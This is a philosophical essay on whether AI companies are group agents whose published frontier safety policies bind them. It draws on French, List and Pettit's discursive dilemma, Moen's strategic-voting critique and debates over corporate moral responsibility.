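# Whether an AI developer is a group agent that can bind itself to safety commitments

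## What AI safety policies are and who can change them

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced AI models, and "severe" to harms on the scale of a biological weapon or a crippling cyberattack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents themselves and can rewrite them, so it is hard to tell whether such a policy is a promise by the company or only a report of what its managers currently plan. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over the more basic question of whether a company can promise or plan at all.

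### What a policy contains

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of such policies in 2023. It sorted the contents of the twelve policies into nine elements and counted how many policies include each. The number of companies was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) collected every public version of their policies in *Silent Revision*.

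| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protection | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Measures against theft of the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on model behaviour, to prevent misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will hold back or stop a release | 9 |
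| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing meant to draw out the most a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often testing takes place | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updating | How the developer will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies provided for changing their policy, but only eight described conditions under which they would stop developing a model. METR counted generously, for example by crediting xAI with capability thresholds based on a document that describes thresholds the company "may utilize". Several of the twelve, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have revised their policies since METR's count.

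The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in the biological and chemical category if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

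Before releasing a model, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, in which reaching a preset score suggests that the model may be near a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group with members from several departments. It can ask for evidence that takes longer and costs more to gather, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

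### If-then commitments, escape clauses and amendment clauses

Most policies centre on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a given capability, specified safeguards must be in place before work or release continues. Roughly, OpenAI's policy requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High capability, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

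A company that makes an if-then commitment usually decides for itself whether the condition has been met. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and test scores only inform that judgment. A company can have just as much discretion over what the commitment then requires. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a critical capability level needs security at a recommended level unless the company "otherwise assess[es] that the level of security applied is adequate". One ground for that assessment is that the security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

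There may be good reasons for this looseness, since the science of testing is young and a rigid rule could easily require the wrong thing. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has broken a commitment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the related complaint that companies' thresholds are often "incomparable or unauditable", so a developer can justify a given speed of release while claiming much the same commitments as its competitors.

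Some policies also contain an escape clause, which lets the company stop following part of the policy under certain conditions. OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model once a competitor had released a similar one. The clause sets more conditions than that summary suggests, but OpenAI itself judges whether most of them are met.

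An amendment clause sets out who may change the policy's text, by what procedure and with what notice. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in electing the board. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect and log what has changed. The clause does not require a waiting period or prohibit any kind of change.

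A company that invokes an escape clause in its policy is still complying with that policy. If it amends the policy instead, it replaces it with a different one, which it can comply with from then on.

Companies often use their power to amend these policies. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' policies, tracing each commitment from one version to the next. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it does not mean that the policies as a whole became 75% weaker. Language models did much of the coding of these changes, and no second person checked it independently, although switching models barely changed the figure.

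Zhu found that companies' published accounts of their revisions left out 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, the accounts showed which kind of commitment had changed, but not how. Companies sometimes revised a policy without changing its version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file of its Frontier AI Framework with one that no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones, but was still labelled version 1.1.

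### Where the policies came from

The practice grew out of voluntary commitments to governments. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which leading AI companies accepted in 2023, lists eight. The companies agreed to red-team their models before major releases, which means having people inside and outside the firm try to make the models misbehave. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Four more commitments concern outside reports of vulnerabilities, ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what models can and cannot do, and research on social harms. The eighth is to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

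The list contains no capability threshold and no commitment to stop. Its safety provisions for particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best one the company already had. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first policy with provisions on thresholds and stopping, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to write one. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu from China, Naver from South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), obliged each of them to publish a safety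 framework before the next summit, in France.

The framework had to contain thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, a plan for keeping risk below them, and a procedure for when a model came too close to them. In the strongest provision, the signatory commits not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep its risk below the thresholds.

The promise to stop is fairly plain on its face, but each signatory decides when it applies, because each sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. Four more companies have since joined, and twelve of the twenty signatories have published the kind of framework they agreed to, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meanwhile, California and the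 European Union have turned parts of the practice into law.

### Who acts for a company

In law, a company is a person separate from the people who own it and work for it. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, but it acts only through people whose acts the law treats as the company's. Its charter, the founding document it files with the state, sets out its basic structure and often its purpose. Shareholders elect the directors and usually have to vote on changes to the charter. The board of directors oversees the business and appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run it from day to day. Some firms take other forms, such as the limited liability company, whose owners have more freedom to divide these powers by agreement.

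A safety policy usually ranks well below the charter, alongside the company's code of conduct and other internal rules. Officers and their staff draft it, and either they or the board adopt it. Whoever had the power to adopt the policy can ordinarily replace it, unless another document prevents them from doing so. Anthropic gives the final decision to its board.

OpenAI's arrangement is less clear. Besides its Preparedness Framework, the company maintains a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and several named officers, including the general counsel, may propose changes to this second framework, and its legal department runs the process. Material changes go "for oversight" to a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group, and to the board of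 an Irish subsidiary, but the clause does not name anyone who must approve a change. Neither company's amendment clause gives shareholders a vote.

As the Irish subsidiary shows, "OpenAI" refers to several legal persons. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the European Union, while the committee that reviews policy changes belongs to the Foundation. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the same committee oversees major model releases and the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to leadership. This arrangement is neither improper nor unusual for a large business, but it makes it harder to say who has committed to what. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI developers from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists a lack of "clear decision authority" among the weaknesses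 it sometimes found in the latest frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Intending and being bound

Any such policy raises two questions. The first is whether the company is an agent with its own intentions, beyond those of the directors and officers who come and go. In philosophy, a group agent is a group organised so that it forms, revises and acts on its own goals and beliefs across varied situations. The second question is whether publishing the policy binds the company or only informs the public of its current plans.

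A company can sincerely intend to do what it publishes without having committed itself to doing it. It can also be committed without intending anything, as when the only director of a shell company with no staff and no plans signs a contract on its behalf. The first case matters more here, and Anthropic's policy contains an example. The policy requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for its work on security, alignment and related matters. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and undertakes only to grade its own progress publicly.

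Anthropic seems to have pursued the goals in its first roadmap in earnest. In April 2026, just over five weeks after the roadmap appeared, it reported that it had met two of them by launching a group of experimental security research projects and finishing an internal study of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. An organisation that sets an aim, puts people to work on it, checks the result and adjusts the aim is doing much of what we ordinarily mean by intending something. Yet if Anthropic had dropped the security projects in March, it would not have broken a promise about them, though it would have had to give itself a bad grade publicly.

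## When a company has beliefs and intentions of its own

Individual people at Anthropic did everything that the company did about its roadmap. Staff wrote the goals, researchers ran the security projects and somebody wrote up the results. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the company itself intended anything. Philosophers who disagree argue that certain ways of organising people make it correct, or at least useful, to credit the group itself with beliefs and intentions, without supposing that it has a mind separate from its members. They have tried to identify which forms of organisation qualify.

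### French's internal decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French started much of the modern debate with his 1979 article "The Corporation as a Moral Person". French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. The first is a chart of posts and levels that shows who answers to whom and who may decide what. The second is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own, which French looked for mainly in the corporation's procedures and established policies. If people in the right posts follow the procedure, and their decision carries out an established policy, then on French's account the corporation has acted for reasons of its own, whatever the private motives of the people who voted.

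OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could almost illustrate French's account, since it specifies who decides on a release and which thresholds guide the decision. If the leadership holds a model back because its safeguards are inadequate, French would say that OpenAI itself acted for that reason, even if one of the executives cared only about bad press.

French gave written policy a large part in making an intention the company's. On a strict reading of his account, if managers follow every procedure but approve a release that breaks the policy, the company would seem not to have intended the release, which is an odd result. Critics such as John Danley also objected that firms often do not make decisions through their official structure. Both problems are reasons to look less at official structure and written policy and more at what the organisation reliably does.

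### What a group needs in order to be an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit, who built the most influential later account, begin with agents in general. An agent has goals, forms representations of its surroundings, and acts on those representations to achieve its goals. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a simple robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright on a table. It has to register each object's position and size and adjust its movements to suit. A sunflower also turns regularly towards the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because it copes with hardly any variation. He then names five things that people need in order to form such an agent together. The fifth, a capacity to make commitments, grows out of the other four.

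A group agent must be flexible in pursuing its purposes. Pettit gives the example of people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None of them can or will attempt a rescue alone, but it is obvious to all of them that they could form a chain, and together they save the child. They act jointly and on purpose, but they are not a group agent, because nothing about the group settles what it would have done if it had had a life raft, or if the child had been in danger on a crumbling cliff during a hike. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would think of.

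A company has what Pettit calls "a plan for making plans", which is a set of procedures for working out what to do across a range of situations. It also keeps the same way of revising its beliefs and aims as its staff changes. Suppose that an OpenAI model does far better than expected on tests of cyberattack skills a week before its release. What OpenAI would do next is at least roughly determined, because its framework sets out who looks at the evidence, what further tests they can ask for and who decides.

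Pettit adds that the situation must fall within the range that the group is organised to handle. This matters for safety policies, which mostly concern events that have not happened yet. METR found that some companies' policies give no conditions for halting development. Their boards could still meet and decide, so these companies are not in the position of the rescuers. But an outsider trying to predict what such a company would do about a model too dangerous to keep training is partly guessing what its directors would decide at the time.

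A group also needs its members to go along with it. Pettit argues that people do this knowingly, whereas ants and bees form colonies that behave like single agents but play their parts more or less mechanically. People know at least roughly what they are contributing to, and they accept that others have parts to play. This acquiescence is intentional only in a weak sense. Climbers who attempt dangerous mountains knowingly risk their health without wanting to, and an employee may knowingly help a company towards its ends while caring only about the wage. The acquiescence need not be voluntary either, since the employee may have no acceptable alternative. An engineer who thinks the safety policy is only for show but runs the required tests anyway still acquiesces in this sense. So a company could intend to follow its policy even if many of its staff do not care whether it does.

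The members need something definite to go along with, and Pettit takes the simplest case from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. A group can authorise a single spokesperson to settle its aims and its view of the facts, and to assign tasks. The spokesperson may leave routine matters to standing procedures while remaining ready to step in. When the spokesperson declares that the group intends something, the declaration makes the intention the group's, because the members have accepted that they will act on it. It therefore can't be mistaken in the way a report could be. Similarly, when Anthropic's directors approve a new version of its policy, they settle what Anthropic will think from then on rather than investigate what it already thinks. Their power to do so depends on the staff, because a policy that everyone at the company ignored would not express any attitude of the company's.

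Pettit concedes that a group under one dictator may be less a group agent than a powerful individual with helpers. Most groups have to combine the views of several people into one set. Hobbes thought majority voting would do this, and it often does, but it can also leave a group with a set of views that no agent could act on.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose an AI developer has a release committee of three. Under the company's policy, the committee pauses a model if and only if the model has crossed a capability threshold (p) and its safeguards fall short (q). All three members accept the policy, and each reasons correctly from their own view of the facts.

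| Member | Has the model crossed the threshold (p)? | Do the safeguards fall short (q)? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee decides every question by majority vote, it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, that the safeguards fall short, that the company must pause when both are true, and that the company should not pause. These conclusions contradict each other, even though each member's views are consistent. Majority votes on connected questions can produce this kind of inconsistency, which is called the discursive dilemma.

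List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, trace the problem to legal scholars who noticed it in courts with several judges. Three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant breached it can split in this way. List and Pettit add a starker case. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition wins by two votes to one, but all three workers reject the sacrifice.

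The votes can be months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Similarly, a company that makes its finding about the threshold in spring and reviews its safeguards in summer can limit how it can later vote on a release without contradicting itself.

List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda includes at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. That is, the member accepts either each proposition on the agenda or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever else on the agenda follows from his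 or her judgments. They then ask for a procedure that turns any such judgments into a view for the group. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, quotes the conditions from List and Pettit's later book, *Group Agency* (2011), where they have these names:

- Universal domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of complete and consistent judgments among the members.
- Collective rationality: the group's resulting judgments are complete and consistent too.
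- Anonymity: all members' judgments have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure meets all four conditions. The release committee shows why for a group of three. Two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q are not both true. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which two members accept a proposition, and systematicity means that the committee must treat all three propositions alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected the claim that p and q are not both true, so completeness requires it to accept that they are both true, which contradicts its rejection of p and of q.

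The argument extends to larger groups. If the number of members is odd, the additional members can split equally between accepting both p and q and accepting neither. If the number is even, a tied vote on "p and q" is enough to cause the contradiction, because the proposition and its negation have equal support.

A group that wants to be consistent must therefore loosen one of the conditions. It could require more than a bare majority. Moen reports that with k propositions, a majority larger than (k−1)/k always gives consistent results, but for three propositions and a committee of three, this means unanimity. Our committee would then reach no view on any of the propositions, and the default would settle the release. Alternatively, a group could hope that its members' opinions line up along a single scale, such as from most to least cautious, in which case majorities stay consistent. List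 and Pettit doubt that a group can count on this, even after long discussion.

Another way to avoid the dilemma is to give some people's judgments more weight. List and Pettit dislike this because it is undemocratic and wastes other members' information. The first complaint matters little in a business. If one person at OpenAI had the final say on every question, the dilemma would not arise there. The theorem therefore applies less to companies as a whole than to bodies within them whose members vote as equals, such as a board of directors.

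List and Pettit prefer to loosen systematicity, so that the group's answer to one question can depend on its answers to others. In Pettit's version, the committee takes a straw vote on each question as it comes up and checks the result against its earlier votes. If the result is consistent with them, the committee adopts it for the time being. If not, the members identify the smallest set of conflicting votes and discuss which to give up. On the release committee, the votes on p and q pass the check, but the vote against pausing conflicts with them. The members can then agree to pause after all, or go back and deny either that the model has crossed the threshold or that the safeguards fall short. If no one will change their vote, Pettit writes, they fail as a group and may have to dissolve it.

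Whatever the committee decides, it ends up with a view that a majority voted against. If the members stand by both findings and the policy, they have to pause the model even though two of the three think they should not. Following a written policy can require this of a group, and Pettit takes this as a sign that the group forms views of its own instead of recording its members' opinions one question at a time.

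But the straw-vote procedure does not favour the pause, because consistency constrains a committee fairly weakly if everything is open to revision. A committee that wants to release the model can just as consistently reopen its finding on the threshold, and little prevents this where a company reaches such findings by "holistic judgment", as OpenAI does. The committee can also keep its findings and ask for an amendment to the policy.

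Under a stricter, premise-based procedure, the committee votes only on p and q and derives the decision from the results, so A, B and C would have to pause. An if-then commitment, taken literally, is a premise-based procedure, because the company decides whether the condition holds and the consequence follows without a further vote. Under a conclusion-based procedure, members vote on the pause itself and then adjust the findings to fit. This committee would release the model and still have to choose which of its two findings to drop.

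### Whether a view of its own means a mind of its own

This result does not establish that the committee has a mind of its own, even though the committee's view is not simply the view of its members. The theorem excludes only procedures that settle every question from the votes on that question alone while treating all members and all questions alike. Under a premise-based procedure, the decision to pause still follows entirely from how A, B and C voted on p and q, together with a rule that people adopted and apply.

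List and Pettit stress that two groups whose members think exactly alike can reach different views if their procedures differ. This is true, but it shows only that to work out a group's view, one has to know its procedure as well as its members' opinions. Similarly, a tennis player can win the match with fewer points than the opponent because of how tennis is scored, and this is no reason to think that the scoring system has a mind.

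Pettit's own conditions also count against the shortcut, because a group view that departs from the members' views is neither sufficient nor necessary for group agency. Three strangers who judge one contest by a premise-based procedure, and then go home, may reach a verdict that most of them reject, but they are no more a group agent than the rescuers on the beach. A board whose members always happened to agree could be a group agent, even though its view would match theirs on every question.

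The argument rests mainly on functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If a company's procedures do for the company roughly what perception, memory and reasoning do for a person, a functionalist has grounds for crediting it with beliefs. The discursive dilemma is less central to the argument, but it explains why List and Pettit think we would miss something if we described only the members.

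Kirk Ludwig thinks we can explain a company's apparent agency without attributing beliefs or intentions to the company itself, although many philosophers have taken corporations as the best example of an organisation whose agency is independent of the people who come and go. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (Ludwig 2017) offers a "deflationary account" of talk about corporate agency, based on status functions. A status function is one that a thing has because people collectively accept that it has it, as a banknote serves as money. Ludwig treats an institutional role, such as that of a director, as a special case, because the role's function is carried out partly through its occupant's intentional actions. A director's vote counts as a vote of the board because people accept the arrangement, but the director casts it and has the intention behind it. On this approach, "the company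 intends to pause" is shorthand for saying that some people in assigned roles have made a decision and the rest accept it as settling what they are to do. The roles remain when their occupants leave, which explains why the company seems to be independent of them.

Pettit could accept most of that description, since he says himself that a group's voice has authority only because members go along with it. He and Ludwig disagree about whether we can do without the shorthand. To replace it fully, Ludwig has to mention the roles, the procedures, the decisions already on record and what future occupants of the roles would accept. That account includes nearly everything Pettit means by a group agent. I think the remaining disagreement has some substance, but it has little bearing on what an AI company will do in the near term.

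Lars Moen, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, goes further and wants to drop group agents from our explanations. Moen points out that the dilemma arises only if members vote sincerely, and that they often have reason not to. Moen's example is a tenure committee whose votes split the same way as the release committee's. Suppose the release committee uses a premise-based procedure, and B and C care most about avoiding a pause and know how the votes stand. B believes that the model has crossed the threshold but votes that it has not, and C votes that the safeguards suffice despite believing that they don't. The committee then releases the model, because it has found by two votes to one on each question that the model is below the threshold and that its safeguards suffice. Its recorded reasoning contains no flaw, although B and C each voted against their own beliefs.

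A conclusion-based procedure would have led to the same release. If B and C had cared most about the findings, then by Moen's analysis they would have secured a pause under either procedure, if necessary by voting for a pause they thought unwarranted. The outcome depends on what members care about, not on the procedure that was supposed to give the group control of its own mind.

Strategic voting can also give a group a belief that none of its members holds. Moen describes a party of three deciding whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. All three members believe that emissions cause global warming, but two vote against that proposition so that the party will have no grounds for supporting the cuts. Anyone who expected the party to believe what the evidence supports would be wrong, and could explain the error only by looking at what the members wanted. Moen made this argument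 in an earlier paper and returns to the dispute with List and Pettit in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023).

List and Pettit suggested two remedies for strategic voting. A group can choose a procedure that suits what its members care about, or try to change what they care about, for instance through a culture in which colleagues approve of honest votes. Moen answers that the first remedy leaves the members' preferences in control. The second works only if members know one another's sincere views and disapprove of dishonest votes even when most of them like the result. A better voting rule will not help either, because Franz Dietrich and List proved that, on connected questions, any procedure that meets a few modest conditions is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation.

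This applies to some real companies more than others. A finding about a model's capabilities usually rests on written test results, so a committee member who denies a clear result has to do so in front of colleagues who have read it. An insincere vote is much easier to pass off as caution or optimism when the evidence is ambiguous. Moen also grants that strategic voting does not make the committee's judgments inconsistent, and Pettit replies that group agency takes no power away from the members, who "remain ultimately in charge". Once the committee has recorded its finding, the staff who prepare the launch act on that finding and not on what B privately believes. Predicting the launch therefore requires knowing the company's official view, even though B's motives explain how the company came to hold it.

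In *Groups as Agents* (2015), Deborah Tollefsen argues that we should treat certain groups as agents. As Moen explains, Tollefsen is an interpretivist who, like List and Pettit, relies on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do from the beliefs and desires it rationally ought to have. If this works reliably, and better than the alternatives, the system is an agent, and there is no further question about whether it has a mind hidden inside. Moen accepts the test for the sake of argument and holds that groups fail it because strategic voting makes these predictions unreliable. But people also deceive themselves and act out of character, and we still predict what they do from their beliefs and desires because it mostly works. Moen answers that a person's errors have a different source, since no one inside a person's head is deliberately feeding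 in false reports. That difference is real, but it counts against treating a company as an agent only if strategic votes are common enough to spoil the predictions.

Anthropic's first roadmap does well on Tollefsen's test, because an observer who had read its goals and knew nothing about anyone at the company could have predicted that it would start the security projects. The safety policies do less well, because someone who treated each published commitment as a settled intention would have failed to predict many of the revisions that Zhu traced. The companies may still have had intentions. They may be easier to predict as agents that want to limit severe risks and keep up with their competitors, and that rewrite their policies when the two aims conflict. An interpretivist would then credit these companies with real intentions about safety, but not always the ones they had published.

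## When a company can be held responsible

Peter French at first argued that corporations were full moral persons. *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?* (Hasnas, 2010) recounts his dispute with the philosopher Thomas Donaldson, who used the examples of a cat stalking a mouse and a computer putting a list of names in order. The cat acts on an intention, and so, in a thin sense, does the computer, but nobody blames either of them. Donaldson also asked whether anyone really wanted corporations to vote, and what it could mean for one to worship as it pleased. French eventually gave up the claim about persons and argued only that a corporation can be a moral "actor". He said such an actor must be able to act intentionally, make rational decisions, consider arguments about its intentions, and respond to events and ethical criticism by changing harmful intentions and behaviour.

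### Three conditions

Pettit proposed a different and influential set of conditions in his 2007 article "Responsibility Incorporated", and he and List used it again in *Group Agency*. On their account, an agent is fit for blame or praise if it meets three conditions:

- It is an autonomous agent facing a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge how the options compare morally.
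- It has the control it needs to choose on the basis of that judgment.

Companies obviously make choices that matter morally, so the dispute is about whether they are autonomous. Pettit infers their autonomy from the discursive dilemma, but this is weak support because the members' votes and the procedure can still determine everything the group concludes. The argument is stronger if autonomy means only that a company's settled procedures and earlier decisions normally determine what it does, rather than the wishes of whoever is present.

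As for moral judgment, Pettit points out that a group can form a view on any proposition its members can put on the agenda and settle by a vote or something similar. A board that can vote on a budget can vote on whether a product is too dangerous to sell. The philosopher John Ladd denied that this amounts to moral judgment, because he held that formal organisations can work out the best means to a given goal but cannot evaluate the goal itself. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations*, reply that people can recognise moral reasons that apply to someone other than themselves, so they can recognise the reasons that apply to their company and design a procedure that takes those reasons into account. Ladd's description might fit a firm whose rules excluded moral questions, but people wrote those rules and can change them.

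A company gains control by assigning some people to carry out its decision and others to step in if they fail. If a board decides to hold back a model and the launch manager starts the release anyway, someone else must have the authority to stop it.

### Whether only individuals act

Manuel Velasquez, who has criticised the idea of corporate moral responsibility since the 1980s, denies that a company acts in the sense that such responsibility requires. He argues that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever originated it, by forming the intention and carrying it out through a body under their direct control. When an AI developer releases a model, an executive signs the approval and an engineer types the command. On his view, only people like these can be morally responsible for the release, because the company has no body.

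French replied that to intend something is to plan it, and that a company's procedures plainly produce plans. Velasquez answered that procedures cannot turn a metaphorical intention into a real one, because real intentions can be present to a conscious mind. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he also argued that a central argument for a separate corporate agent rests on the fallacy of division, which assumes that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. Ten people can surround a house although none of them surrounds it alone, but it does not follow that some eleventh thing surrounds it. David Rönnegard thinks critics can argue more simply from autonomy alone, since a company's intentions are never independently its own.

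In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Björnsson and Hess reply with the example of Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals committed to both profit and protecting the environment. Its board votes to start making steel additives because this follows from Acme's commitments and the state of the market. The directors need not care about steel additives, and some may care more about rivers than Acme does. They influence what Acme does, but events in a person's brain also influence what the person does, and we don't conclude that the person has lost control. Björnsson and Hess think control depends in both cases on whether the agent's own commitments reliably shape that influence. Hess has defended corporate free will at more length in separate work.

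The comparison with the brain is imperfect because a director, unlike a neuron, can read the company's policy and decide to ignore it. The reply therefore works only for companies whose members mostly decide from the company's point of view, and whether they do will vary from firm to firm. But Velasquez's requirement also looks too strict. It is hard to see why blame should depend on moving one's own limbs rather than on controlling what happens, and a company has a good deal of control if its staff carry out its decisions whatever they privately think. Blaming the company also doesn't excuse the executive who signed the approval.

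### Whether a company has to feel guilty

When we blame people, we usually assume they can see they did wrong and feel bad about it. Companies, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing. Björnsson and Hess accept for the sake of argument that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt. As LeBar (2019) points out, they therefore have to show that the company itself has the relevant capacity, not just the people in it.

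Björnsson and Hess begin by asking what guilt does. People who feel guilty believe that they are to blame, keep their attention on what they did, accept the burden of making amends and try to change. They do this at least partly because of the wrong itself, and not only to protect their standing. In Björnsson and Hess's example, a competitor publishes evidence that the company Acme has polluted a river with its new production line. Acme investigates, and its board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. The company reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant, donates to causes connected with the river and begins an expensive cleanup. Employees also become more careful about pollution without being told to.

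All this could happen even if many staff privately thought the accusation was false. Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme would still have reacted with something close enough to guilt for the purposes of moral responsibility. They suggest that the conflict between Acme's new values and the habits it formed under the old ones can substitute for the pain of guilt, because it disrupts the company in a way the company is motivated to avoid.

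Acme may only be managing its reputation. Björnsson and Hess answer that a company can pay compensation simply because it holds that one should do so after causing harm. It may have adopted that position partly for the sake of its image, but people's sense of guilt may also have self-interested origins. They may be right, but their example doesn't show it well, because Acme acts after a public outcry, when a company that cared only about its image would do much the same. A better example would be an AI developer whose staff discover that it released a model without a test its policy required, when nobody outside knows. If the company discloses the lapse, runs the test and changes its release procedure, it is doing most of what we want guilt to make people do.

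A company may not need to be capable of guilt to be held responsible. Collins and Lawford-Smith consider only duties to act, such as keeping promises and repairing harm, and leave aside duties to feel or think something. They argue that being a group doesn't prevent a company from having duties to act. In *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm start instead from a company's relationships. Their central requirement is that the company can recognise its authority relations with other moral agents. An AI developer would therefore have to be able to treat a complaint that it broke its policy as a claim it has to answer, and not merely as bad publicity.

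### Whether blame falls on the innocent

Hasnas thinks these arguments start from a mistake. He says "corporation" is an abstract collective noun, and asking whether one is autonomous treats a changing network of people as a thing. He asks instead what blaming a company changes in practice, and answers that it authorises punishment. *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus* (Hasnas 2019) restates why he thinks this is unjust. Punishing a company means taking its money, and the cost falls on customers who pay more, employees who lose jobs or pay, and shareholders whose stock loses value, even if they did nothing wrong.

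Pettit argued that if we never hold companies responsible, no one will answer for some wrongs. People can organise themselves so that harm predictably follows but no individual is culpable, and they would then have an incentive to incorporate for that purpose. Suppose a tester at an AI company accurately reports an ambiguous result, a safety committee reasonably relies on a summary that omits the ambiguity, and the executives reasonably rely on the committee. The company releases a dangerous model, but it is hard to find anyone who deserves much blame. Hasnas replies that damages, regulators' fines and loss of reputation already fill this gap. He notes that civil damages are usually about ten times as large as criminal fines.

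But Hasnas can't object to punishment just because innocent people end up paying, since damages cost the same customers, employees and shareholders money too. He needs a moral difference between making a company repair a harm and making it suffer for one. There probably is such a difference, but it is only a reason not to punish companies, and they could still be held responsible in other ways.

Enron, the American energy company, ranked its traders by the money they brought in, gave large bonuses to those at the top and fired the bottom 10 to 15 per cent. Even Hasnas finds it perfectly intelligible to call Enron morally responsible for the misconduct this encouraged, as long as the phrase is shorthand and isn't used to justify punishment. That is enough for much of what people want when an AI developer breaks its safety policy, namely an explanation, a correction and a reason to trust its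 next policy more or less than the last. His substitutes for blame also work less well for AI developers than for ordinary businesses, because damages usually require someone who has suffered harm, and a developer can skip a promised test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

### What competition does to control

An AI developer deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon faces a moral choice. To judge it, the company needs a way to weigh safety reasons against commercial ones. At OpenAI, the leadership does any weighing of the Safety Advisory Group's advice against revenue or a rival's launch date. This arrangement satisfies Pettit's account, which requires only that the people who decide for the company can consider both kinds of reason. A developer without a safety policy could also meet that requirement, so it could not escape blame by keeping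 the question off its agenda.

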